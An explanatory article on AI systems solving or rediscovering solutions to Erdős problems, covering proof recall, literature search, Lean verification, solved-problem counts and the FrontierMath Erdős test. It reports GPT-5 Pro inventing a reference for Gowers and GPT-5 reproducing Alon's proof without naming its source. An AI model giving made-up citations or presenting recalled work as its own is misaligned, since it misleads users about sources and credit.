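In #659, Erdős asked for n points in the plane that determine at most a constant times n/√(log n) different distances, although any four of the points determine at least three. Aletheia took the points from a lattice that contains no squares or equilateral triangles. While checking the literature, the team found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which presents an argument by Sheffer and Ben Lund. The post was not meant as a full answer to Erdős's question, and it omits one arrangement of four points with only two distances, formed by four corners of a regular pentagon. Aletheia's proof also covers that arrangement.

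The source for #935 was the post that van Doorn recognized after the study came out. The powerful part of a number is what remains after removing the primes that divide it only once, so for 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 it is 2³ · 3² = 72. Aletheia answered one of the problem's three questions by showing that the powerful part of a product such as n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed every fixed multiple of n². The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, and each gives two consecutive numbers, 8y² and x², that equal their own powerful parts, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. It is then enough to choose solutions for which the next number, x² + 1, is divisible by the square of a large prime.

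Van Doorn had posted this construction on 20 November 2025 in a comment on a different problem, #367, which contains almost the same question. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs and confirmed that it had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. These facts all but rule out copying from van Doorn, but they don't show that the model invented the construction. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so the model could have learned the ideas behind it from many other sources.

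### #1089: how many points before there must be n distances?

Erdős wrote g_d(n) for the smallest number such that every set of g_d(n) points in d-dimensional space determines at least n different distances. For example, g_2(3) = 6, because the five corners of a regular pentagon determine only two distances, while any six points in the plane determine at least three. Problem #1089 asks for an estimate of g_d(n) and, in particular, whether g_d(n)/d^(n−1) approaches a limit when n stays fixed and d grows.

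If s = n − 1, then g_d(n) is one more than the size of the largest set with at most s distances, so the problem is to find how large such a set can be.

The points whose d coordinates consist of s ones and d − s zeros form a large set. There are (d choose s) of them, one for each way to choose the positions of the ones. Two different points that have s − j ones in common differ by 1 in exactly 2j coordinates, so the distance between them is √(2j). Because j can only be 1, 2, …, s, there are at most s distances. With s = 2, the distances are √2 and 2.

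For the other direction, Aletheia cited a 1983 theorem by Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton, which says that a set in d-dimensional space with at most s distances has at most (d + s choose s) points. Bounds like this come from linear algebra. Each point a of the set is assigned a polynomial, the product of the factors |x − a|² − δ² over all distances δ that occur. This polynomial is zero at every other point of the set but not at a, so none of the polynomials is a linear combination of the others. There are therefore at most as many of them as the dimension of the space of polynomials that contains them. The simplest count of that dimension gives a bound slightly larger than (d + s choose s), which the 1983 theorem lowers to exactly that number.

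Together the two bounds give

(d choose n − 1) + 1 ≤ g_d(n) ≤ (d + n − 1 choose n − 1) + 1.

For n = 3 and d = 100, this puts g_d(n) between 4,951 and 5,152. Dividing by d² = 10,000 gives a value between 0.4951 and 0.5152. In general, each binomial coefficient is a product of n − 1 factors close to d, divided by (n − 1)!. As d grows, both sides divided by d^(n−1) approach the same number, so for every n from 2 upwards

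g_d(n)/d^(n−1) → 1/(n − 1)!.

(For n = 1 the limit is 2, since two points are always enough to determine one distance.)

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American credits Gemini with finding this remark, but according to the study, human experts eventually discovered it, and Aletheia's log never shows the agent opening the 1981 paper. The log mentions the 1983 sequel many times, and the two papers have very similar bibliographic details.

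Feng and colleagues had to count #1089 as an independent rediscovery under their own definition, but they call it a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. Their suspicion is reasonable, because Aletheia recalled the sequel so well that its training data probably included the original too. However, the theorem Aletheia openly cited supplies nearly all of the proof. Someone who knew that theorem but had never seen the remark could finish the problem using only the standard example with zeros and ones.

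### Reasoning or recall

The earlier authors deserve credit for the theorem however the model reached it, as Feng and colleagues say. The disagreement is over whether the model worked out the proof or recalled it. A model that worked it out may be able to solve similar problems that nobody has solved. If the model recalled the proof, its success depends on someone else having solved the problem first, and anyone who publishes the output as new is presenting another person's work as their own, even if unknowingly.

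Search logs are the most direct evidence because they show which pages an agent opened while it was working. Feng and colleagues read them to make sure that none of the four solutions came straight from the earlier source. But logs can't show what a model absorbed in training, or rule out an indirect source, such as a later survey that repeats the argument without naming its origin. For the stronger version of #75, the logs didn't settle whether the solution drew on earlier work.

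A paper's date can help show whether a model could have seen its result in training, when logs cannot. In August 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro an optimization theorem from a recent paper, and the model strengthened it. In a paper with colleagues, he reported that the original paper was too recent to be in the training data, that the reasoning record contained no web search, and that the model's proof was quite different from the one in the original paper's later, stronger version. Few of the Erdős cases have all three kinds of evidence.

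Outsiders can check only the third kind, a difference between the proofs, for themselves. For #281, an AI solution differed from the one already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues still list it as a new result. Similarity is harder to interpret because two people who solve an easy problem often write the same few lines. A match therefore means much less for #397 or #1089 than it would for a 50-page proof.

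A better test would compare a model's proof with the closest texts in its training data. In a Lean community (2025) discussion of another AI solution to an Erdős problem, TongKe Xue asked whether that closeness could be measured when AI labs keep their training data private. Without access to the data, outsiders can judge only whether a model could plausibly have seen a source.

Aletheia produced its own solution in eight of its 13 answers, and earlier solutions have been found for four of those eight. Feng and colleagues consider this rate of duplication very unusual by the standards of human research. They suggest that the solutions are so simple that they would have drawn no attention if a person had found them. If so, the problems a model can solve are easy ones that somebody has probably already solved in passing. But a model that recalls proofs would produce the same pattern, since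 it would succeed most often where a proof had already been published. The rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

### Alon's proof without Alon's name

The strongest sign of recall comes from a question outside Bloom's list, about error-correcting codes, that Guruswami and Gopalan put to GPT-5. Given n points and some lists of pairs of those points, a group of two or more points passes a list if the number of listed pairs inside the group is even. The question is how many lists are needed to ensure that no group passes all of them. For three points, one list with all three pairs is enough, because a group of two contains one listed pair and the group of three contains three. In coding theory, the lists are parity checks and the groups are cliques, so a code with this property is called clique-avoiding.

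Choosing the lists at random shows that n lists are always enough. GPT-5 wrongly argued that this bound was essentially the best possible. When the two researchers challenged one of its faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 lists are needed, rounded down if n is odd.

A group can be described by n variables, one for each point, equal to 1 if the point belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The number of listed pairs inside the group is then a sum of products of two variables, a polynomial of degree 2. A group passes all r lists if r such polynomials are even. One more condition, of degree 1, requires the group to have an even number of points. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, if the degrees of such conditions add up to less than the number of variables, the number of solutions is even. Here the degrees add up to 2r + 1, which is less than n if n is even and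 r is smaller than n/2. The empty group is one solution, so there must be another. That group passes every list, and it contains at least two points because it isn't empty and has an even number of them. When n is odd, the argument can be applied after leaving out one point.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that needs no more lists than GPT-5's lower bound. This gave them the exact answer to a question they had been curious about for years. Alon's earlier paper contained the same answer. His construction was different, but his proof of the lower bound was exactly the same as GPT-5's.

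When a later query brought up Alon's paper, GPT-5 Pro cited the exact theorem number. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. The two arguments are identical, and the paper was old enough that it could have been in the model's training data, which supports their conclusion.

Some details suggest that the model may not have recalled the proof from memory. One of GPT-5's faulty arguments already contained the idea of using quadratic polynomials, and on other attempts the model set up the polynomials correctly but derived only a weaker bound, which looks more like working towards a proof than reciting one. Chevalley–Warning is also a natural tool once the polynomials are in place, and GPT-5 Pro may have found Alon's paper by searching the web. Recall remains the more likely explanation, but the available evidence doesn't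 prove it.

Anyone who gets a proof from a model can open a new conversation and ask what is known about the problem, which takes only a few minutes.

### Why Lean cannot settle novelty

Several of the AI solutions came with a proof in Lean, which gives readers good reason to trust them. But Lean doesn't compare a proof with earlier papers, so it also accepts proofs of results that have already been published. Tao's proof of #987 was correct, but Erdős had already solved the problem.

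In principle, a complete library of formal mathematics could reveal duplicates, because a new theorem could be matched against the old ones. But Lean's library is far from complete, and the results in question are among the least likely to be in it. A passing remark from 1981 that its own authors didn't connect with Erdős is unlikely to be translated into Lean. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification can't help with unacknowledged recall, misread questions or finding earlier solutions.

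### #728: a new answer by a familiar method

By 4 January 2026, ten days after the embarrassment over #333, Barreto and Price had a solution to #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto used Aristotle to turn it into a Lean proof. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, and calls #728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. Tao describes the solution as "more or less" autonomous, because the system had received some feedback on a first attempt.

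The problem is to find how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·k!. Erdős's original wording allows trivial answers. If a = n, for instance, the two products are identical and the gap is b, which can be any whole number. Only a few months earlier, users of the website had worked out that he probably meant a and b to stay below a fixed fraction of n.

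The AI proof shows that the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) divides the central binomial coefficient (2m choose m). When k = 2, this holds for m = 5, because 21 divides 252, but fails for m = 4, because 15 doesn't divide 70.

A theorem by Ernst Kummer explains the difference. The number of times a prime p divides C(m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carry, so 3 doesn't divide 70. The number 5 is written 12, and adding it to itself involves two carries, so 9 divides 252.

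The aim is therefore to find a number m that produces many carries in base p for every prime p up to 2k. (Larger primes cause no trouble.) A digit of at least p/2 forces a carry, and on average at least a third of the digits of a randomly chosen m are that large. For m near a large number M, this gives on the order of log M/log log M carries or more, while usually only about log log M are needed. A choice of m can fail for a prime p if m has too few large digits in base p, or if one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. Both are so rare that, even after adding up the failures for all the primes, some m between M and 2M works for all of them.

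Pomerance had already proved in 2014 that for any fixed k, the number m + k divides C(m) for almost all m. His proof also used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if they were random. According to Sothanaphan, the new proof differs in that it lets k grow with log m and handles a whole binomial coefficient instead of a single factor.

An older result comes even closer to the statement. Erdős once posed a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, and the published solutions show that for almost all m the product (m + 1)(m + 2)⋯(m + k) divides C(m), as long as k is at most a small constant times log m. The binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) is that product divided by k!, so it divides C(m) as well. Gaps of a small multiple of log n therefore already followed from these solutions. The AI proof adds the large multiples, for which it needs the factor k!.

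Pomerance's later note shows how close his method is to the model's, and Barreto stresses that the solution to #728, like those to #401 and #729, closely follows earlier human arguments. Neither Barreto nor Feng and colleagues can say whether the model drew on Pomerance's paper or came to the same method because it is a natural approach to the problem. Mathematicians often adapt one another's methods and are expected to cite them. In this case, people added the citations afterwards. A forum user called KoishiChan searched the literature, Tao found further papers, and Sothanaphan described how the proof relates to earlier work in a section on provenance.

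## 2026: how many problems changed status, and by what means

The AI contributions wiki and the Erdős problems site's own database show that AI tools helped move fewer problems into the solved column than Scientific American reported in February 2026, and that literature search accounted for a smaller share of them. The magazine put the number at "about 100" since October and said most were solved through "a kind of souped-up literature search".

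### Published solutions that AI searches found

The table covers two finds by visitors to the site in early autumn 2025, the ten from the October search with GPT-5, and the five solutions that Aletheia cited in December.

| Problem | Subject | Date found | Tool | Paper that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 | Cycles through one edge in graphs of chromatic number ℵ₁ | Before 11 October 2025 | Language model | Thomassen, 1983 |
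| 1008 | Large subgraphs without cycles of length four | Before 11 October 2025 | Language model | Conlon, Fox and Sudakov, 2014 |
| 339 | Sums of distinct members of a basis | 11 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, 2003 |
| 223 | How often the largest distance can occur among n points | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Swanepoel, 2009 |
| 494 (statement corrected) | Recovering a set from the sums of its k-element subsets | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Gordon, Fraenkel and Straus, 1962 |
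| 515 | Paths to infinity for entire functions | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman, 1984 |
| 621 | Sets of edges that meet every triangle of a graph | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Norin and Sun, 2016 |
| 822 | Density of the numbers n + φ(n), where φ is Euler's function | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Gabdullin, Iudelevich and Luca, 2024 |
| 883 (second part) | Graphs that join numbers with no common factor | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Sárközy, 1999 |
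| 903 | Number of blocks in a block design | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Erdős, Fowler, Sós and Wilson, 1985 |
| 1043 | Shadow of a polynomial | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Pommerenke, 1961 |
| 1079 | Vertices with many edges among their neighbours | By 17 October 2025 | GPT-5 | Bollobás and Thomason, 1981 |
| 333 | Covering sparse sets with pairwise sums | 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia | Erdős and Newman, 1977 |
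| 591 | Two-colourings of the ordinal ω^(ω²) | 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia | Schipperus, 2010 |
| 705 | Colouring unit distance graphs of large girth | 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia | O'Donnell, 1999 |
| 992 | Discrepancy of sequences αx₁, αx₂, … | 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia | Berkes and Philipp, 1994 |
| 1105 | Edge colourings without rainbow cycles or paths | 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia | Montellano-Ballesteros and Neumann-Lara, 2005 (cycles); Yuan, 2021 (paths) |

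The list is incomplete. The early January copy of the wiki already had 19 rows for literature searches that found a full solution, before Google DeepMind published Aletheia's results.

In Problem #494, Erdős asked whether the list of all sums of k distinct numbers from a set determines the set when k is greater than 2. Gordon, Fraenkel and Straus proved that it does if the set is large enough compared with k. It doesn't for k = 3 and the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, −15}. These six numbers add up to zero, so the sum of any three is minus the sum of the other three. Reversing every sign therefore gives a different set with the same list of sums.

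Problems did not always change status on the site because an AI system had found a solution. Visitors learned of the paper that settles #333 from another user, not from Aletheia.

### The claim of "about 100"

Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, compares dated copies of the site's database and counts the changes in each month:

| Month | Listed problems newly marked solved | Problems added to the list already solved |
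|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 |
| November | 3 | 0 |
| December | 21 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| February | 8 | 0 |
| March | 8 | 1 |
| April | 22 | 11 |
| May | 19 | 0 |
| June | 3 | 0 |
| July | 12 | 0 |
| August | 5 | 0 |
| September | 14 | 1 |
| October (to the 17th) | 0 | 0 |

From October to January, 80 listed problems changed from unsolved to solved, including those in which AI played no part. Eight more changed in February. Even if AI had helped with all 88, "about 100" can't be right.

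The number of problems listed as solved had risen by a net 97 by the end of January, which is close to 100. That figure includes 24 problems that joined the list already solved, and subtracts six that lost their solved status and one that disappeared from the list. It counts solved problems whether or not AI helped. The magazine cites Tao's wiki as its source, so it may instead have counted rows there without separating full solutions from partial results. In the January copy of the wiki, 43 literature searches had found a full or partial solution.

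The 19 full solutions in that copy equal less than a quarter of the 80 changes. Adding all five of Aletheia's citations would raise the share to 30%. Literature search therefore did not account for most of the newly solved problems, though it may still have been the most common kind of help, since finding a partial result is also useful.

Mathematicians marked five or six problems a month as solved before the autumn, and an average of 20 a month from October to January. Some of the increase probably came from the extra attention the site was getting, which brought in more people as well as more use of AI models.

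### What the wiki recorded up to June

The wiki's editors later stopped updating it, and its last data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* counts the problems in each category:

| What AI did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Searched for earlier or related literature | 77 |
| Worked on the problem in collaboration with people | 116 |
| Worked largely alone, with no comparable literature identified | 57 |
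| Worked largely alone, with comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| Worked largely alone, building on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Wrote a known proof or result in Lean | 184 |

*From Solvers to Research* explains that the rows include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and that the same problem can appear in several categories, so these are not counts of solved problems. The five categories other than Lean add up to 311, while the database shows only 146 listed problems newly marked solved between September 2025 and the end of June.

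The wiki is more useful for following how the work changed. It had 65 rows for literature searches in early January and 84 at the end of June, so people added only 19 in almost six months, after adding most of the first 65 in about three. They may have stopped recording searches that had become routine, but they had also searched the most promising part of the list by then, some of it several times.

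Meanwhile, models were producing more proofs. In 81 cases, a model worked largely alone on a problem for which nobody knew of comparable literature at the start. People later found such literature for 24 of these, or 30%. The share was half for the eight solutions Aletheia produced itself in December, and Tao remarked in January that most of the problems AI had solved turned out to have earlier solutions. The comparison is rough because the wiki's 81 cases include results that don't fully solve a problem. The 30% can also rise, since readers have had less time to find earlier sources for the newest proofs.

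### Why the site's totals can't simply be subtracted

The site's published totals seem to offer an easier way to measure progress:

| Date | Problems | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The first row comes from Sawhney and Sellke, the second from Feng and colleagues, the third from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and the last from Willems. Over the whole period, the number of unsolved problems fell by 40. But according to the monthly counts, 143 listed problems changed status to solved between November 2025 and 17 October 2026.

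Between the first copy of the database, in September 2025, and the one from 17 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems settled 177 listed problems. The number of unsolved problems still rose from 640 to 645, because Bloom and his helpers added about 176 unsolved ones and six others lost their solved status.

The total also depends on which labels are counted as open. On 2 February 2026 Huschenbeth counted 685 open problems, the same number as Sawhney and Sellke three months earlier, although 52 listed problems had changed status to solved in between. He counted only problems labelled "open", "verifiable" or "falsifiable". Willems also counts problems labelled "decidable" as unsolved, along with those that mathematicians have shown they can't prove, or can't disprove, from the usual axioms of set theory. Bloom colours most of these green, as solved. There were 20 such problems in October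 2026, so a total can shift by up to 20 without any new mathematics.

Finally, the database records when someone updates a problem's status, which may be long after a proof appears, or even decades after if the solution was found in an old journal. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of proofs, including solutions to many well-known Erdős problems. By 17 October none of that month's proofs had changed a status in the database. Five problems that already had a solution in Lean were still marked as unsolved, because a Lean proof can go into the database before anyone reviews it. The figure of 576 is therefore probably too low.

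### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture (problem #90). Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a large square grid of n points with neighbours one unit apart, almost every point has four others at that distance. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2n pairs. If we shrink the grid until five steps make one unit, almost every point has 12 others at distance one, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and there are about 6n pairs. Larger grids and better choices of scale raise the number of pairs per point without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more such pairs than these grids, but the model found one that does.

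Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within days and substantially improved the model's result within weeks. The proof was 18 pages long, but according to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library.

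Earlier that spring, Price had used an AI model to obtain a proof of another Erdős problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for 60 years. Physics World contrasts it with earlier AI solutions, which used standard techniques. Mathematicians had followed Erdős in treating the question in terms of probability, but the model took a different approach and proved it in less than a page. In August OpenAI announced ten new results by a model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

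Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of comparable importance and difficulty by August 2026, so most of the wiki's 57 cases of largely independent work involve lesser problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that people generally regard the January solutions, including those that turned out to be new, as low-hanging fruit.

### FrontierMath Erdős

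Bloom had criticized the use of his list as a test of AI because the problems differ so much in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. In August 2026 he and Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, made a test from the hardest problems on the list. From the 652 then listed as open, Bloom picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The test, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

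Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, #74 and #126, and the other four models settled none. The run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. In further attempts with larger budgets and other changes, Astra also settled #1, #548 and #571, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

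Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best construction had a largest member of about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest member can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ for suitable large n.

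By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month. *From Solvers to Research* counts 719 manuscripts in that collection, grouped into 372 families of related results, and reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also promises better citations in future releases, which matter for a collection this size because outside readers have to work out which results someone had already published.

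A model could solve one of the 68 conjectures from memory if it had learned a published proof that nobody had connected with Erdős's question. Hall's counterexample to #707, for example, had been in print since 1947. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that choosing open problems rules out success by memory, because an open problem has "no complete solution in the literature". They say nobody knew a proof of any of the conjectures in August 2026, so a model trained before then could not have learned one. But Bloom chose the problems from his own list, where "open" means that he knows of no solution. Cutting off the internet during the test only stops a model from looking up an overlooked proof, so it could still remember one from training.

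The risk is much smaller for these problems than for the list as a whole. Specialists have worked on most of them for decades. Most were also on the site when GPT-5 and Aletheia went through the open problems in 2025, and neither found a published solution to them. But both searches may have missed the same papers.

Astra's repeated attempts are some evidence that it was not reproducing a single published proof. It disproved #74 six times and proved #126 four times, and on a first reading Bloom and Adamczewski found three distinct arguments for each. A model that had memorized one proof would be more likely to repeat it. The two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same, which could mean either that Astra recalled a proof or that the problem has one natural approach. Specialists can now compare the proofs with the older literature, which is a much narrower task than searching for a solution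 without knowing what it looks like.

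## What the finds show about the mathematical literature

Most of the papers that settled these problems were in journals that a university library could supply. Mathematicians missed them because nothing linked Erdős's questions to the papers that answered them. Mathematicians disagree about whether this happens throughout mathematics or mainly with Erdős problems.

### How a solution gets lost

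The Erdős cases show at least eight ways for an answer to drop out of sight:

| What hid the answer | Problem | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| A side remark | 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper on sets of points with few distances |
| Another field's vocabulary | 515 | A 1984 theorem about subharmonic functions |
| Another language | 1043 | A German paper of 1959, which contains the main argument |
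| An unpublished thesis | 705 | A doctoral thesis of 1999 |
| An answer older than the question | 707 | A paper of 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős asked |
| A vague title | 490 | "On a problem of P. Erdős", 1976 |
| A review that omits the point | 1043 | A 1961 paper whose MathSciNet review leaves out the relevant remark |
| A result that seemed too small to publish | 659 | A blog post of 2014, which contains most of the answer |

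A solution can be overlooked for several reasons at once, as happened with #1043. Only the answers in the thesis and the German paper were hard to obtain or read. Darby's unpublished proof for #591 is a clearer example of a hard-to-obtain answer than the thesis, whose result also appeared in a journal. Anyone with a good library could have read the other answers but had no reason to open the papers.

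Following citations from a question often fails to find its answer because it leads only to later papers that mention the question. Hall's paper came before Erdős asked his question, so it could not cite it. The 1981 and 1984 papers came after Erdős's questions, but their authors did not connect their results with him. Even Erdős could lose track of an answer. He and Graham posed #333 in 1980, three years after his own paper with Newman had in effect settled it. Feng and colleagues find this somewhat puzzling.

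Results that seemed too small to publish are the hardest to document because most leave no trace, and some may never be found, however good the search.

### How many solutions were lost

Bloom listed about 695 problems as open when GPT-5 searched them in October 2025. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of them, or about 1.4%. At the end of the month, with those ten marked as solved, 685 were still listed as open.

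The true share must be higher, because this figure counts only what one search found. That search is known to have missed eight others, which bring the total to 18, or 2.6%, and there may be more that nobody has found.

Biologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a stream. They catch and remove fish in two rounds and compare the catches. Suppose the list had N lost solutions and each search finds any one of them with probability p. The first search finds about pN. The second finds about p(1 − p)N, because the first has already removed its share. If the two catches are c₁ and c₂, then

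N = c₁² / (c₁ − c₂).

The number of listed problems with published solutions can be estimated from two successive searches by squaring the first count and dividing by the difference between the two counts. GPT-5 found 10 published solutions and Aletheia cited five two months later, so the estimate is 10²/(10 − 5) = 20 problems, or 2.9% of the list. If Aletheia's count also includes the four problems that it solved itself and that people later traced to earlier work, the second count is nine and the estimate rises to 10²/(10 − 9) = 100 problems, or 14%.

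Two searches establish little about the total, as the gap between 20 and 100 shows. The method also assumes that both systems search equally well and that all the lost solutions are equally easy to find. If Aletheia searched better, the estimate is too high. It is too low if some solutions are much harder to find than others, because the first search finds the easy ones and leaves the harder ones for the second. A total of 20 looks too small, since 18 are already known.

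The percentage also depends on what the lost solutions are compared with. Bloom had marked 420 problems as solved by the end of October, including GPT-5's ten. Adding the other eight gives 428 problems with an answer, about 4% of which were still listed as open at the start of October.

These percentages don't carry over to mathematics as a whole. Erdős asked many of the listed questions in passing and others forgot them, so their answers were more likely than most to go unnoticed. The problems still listed as open were those left after people had found the easier references. The percentages are also shares of questions rather than theorems, and nobody knows how many published theorems answer a question that someone still thinks is open.

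Withdrawn papers offer some evidence of duplication in research more generally. Rao and colleagues studied more than 14,000 preprints withdrawn from arXiv, the main online archive for mathematics papers, and found that 2.5% were withdrawn because their results were already in the literature. That is about 350 papers, in an archive of more than 2.4 million. But the count includes only papers whose authors noticed the duplication and chose to withdraw. Other authors may never have noticed, or may have added a citation and left the paper up. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, cite the study as evidence that researchers need better search tools.

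### The case that mathematics is hard to search

Drawing on their search, Sawhney and Sellke write in their chapter of Bubeck and colleagues' paper that mathematics contains far more results than any one person can keep in mind, and that GPT-5 gives mathematicians access to "the collective breadth of the mathematical literature". They say that researchers often need a result from another field "which surely exists", and that GPT-5 can find it from a vague description. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath agrees that language models "have proven their worth at literature search".

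Gowers had this experience in his own research when he wanted to know whether a set of functions was compact, meaning that every sequence in the set has a subsequence converging to a member of it. The set consisted of the functions that stay below a bell curve and whose Fourier transforms do too. In 22 seconds, GPT-5 gave him a proof based on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had not heard of. He checked online that the lemma existed, and estimates that the answer saved him one to three hours.

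When he asked a follow-up question, GPT-5 Pro first gave him an invented reference, attributed to someone who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it named a real paper but got the authors wrong. As far as he can tell, that paper contains exactly the result he wanted.

Finding an old result can also lead to a new one. After GPT-5 pointed Zhivotovskiy to the paper on optimization with several goals, he extended his own theorem to cover the same kind of approximation. In the older result, the number of points needed is on the order of ((log R)/ε)^(d−1), where d is the number of goals, ε is the allowed error, and R measures how widely the values range. For convex sets, his extension replaces log R with log(1/ε), so the expression no longer grows with R. With two goals, an error of 0.1 and R equal to a million, the older expression is about 138 and the new one about 23,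 ignoring constant factors.

Alexander and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a particular theorem. Three research mathematicians described theorems they knew, from memory and in ordinary language, which gave 111 queries. The researchers then checked whether each tool returned the right theorem, or at least the right paper, among its first 20 results:

| Tool | Right theorem | Right paper |
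|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 19.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | not reported |
| Google, limited to arXiv | not possible | 37.8% |
| Their own search engine | 45.0% | 56.8% |

Every theorem was in a freely available paper, and the person describing it knew it existed, but the two language models found fewer than three in ten. The test counted the right paper with the wrong theorem number as a miss, even though a mathematician who opened the paper might still have found the theorem. It also measured single requests, whereas Sawhney and Sellke made several queries per problem and followed up the results. Both models are now old, and few of the queries came from Erdős's main fields.

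Their engine holds 9.2 million theorems, nearly all from arXiv. For each one, a language model writes a short description without symbols. Another model turns the description into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings give similar lists, and the engine returns the theorems whose lists are closest to that of the query. With the smallest model they tried, searching these descriptions found 25.2% of the theorems, compared with 9.0% when searching the original formulas. This supports the view that notation and vocabulary make many results hard to find. The engine's lead over the other tools may be somewhat inflated, because its designers used the same queries to choose its settings.

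A search engine built on arXiv would miss much of the older literature. The archive opened in 1991, and five of GPT-5's ten October finds were published before then. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers, dated 1826 to 2025, and 1,900 textbooks. A statement such as "every such set is finite" means little on its own, so a language model adds the earlier definitions and results it depends on. An AI agent that resolved an open conjecture used an early version of the engine to find a key technical result, but Ju and colleagues report no test of how often the engine finds the right theorem.

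Both engines should help people find results stated in unfamiliar vocabulary or published under vague titles. They are less suited to finding side remarks, because they index labelled statements. Alexander and colleagues collect only theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, so their engine would not contain the remark that answers #1089 even if the paper were on arXiv. Ju and colleagues also limit their engine to papers from 180 widely cited journals, which excludes theses and blog posts. A language model that reads whole papers can still find answers these engines omit.

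### The case that Erdős problems are unusual

Sutherland told Scientific American that Erdős problems are "in a category of their own", because solving one usually has no broader consequences. According to the magazine, a solution to one of the more obscure problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it. That would explain why so many solutions were overlooked, since each paper that uses a theorem gives later readers another way to find it.

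Carlo Pagano, who worked on Google DeepMind's study, also told the magazine that Erdős problems "are not great in some sense" and that researchers should test AI on problems of broader interest. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly distinguish the many obscure problems AI has solved from #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

Feng and colleagues write that, in their experience, people very rarely duplicate published results "in the modern era of communication". The dates of the finds are partly evidence against modern communication as the explanation, since four of GPT-5's ten solutions appeared after 2000, including one in 2016 and one in 2024. But an overlooked solution leads to duplicated research only if someone works on the problem again, and few people were working on most of these problems.

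The two sides also mean partly different things by a lost result. Hall's counterexample to #707 had apparently been lost to everyone, whereas O'Donnell's theorem and the lemma that Gowers needed were well known to specialists. Sawhney and Sellke's argument depends only on the second kind of loss, in which some specialists know a result but the person who needs it does not. This kind must be far more common, because every mathematician is a non-specialist in most of mathematics. The Erdős finds are weaker evidence that many theorems have been lost to everyone.

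### Evidence from outside the list

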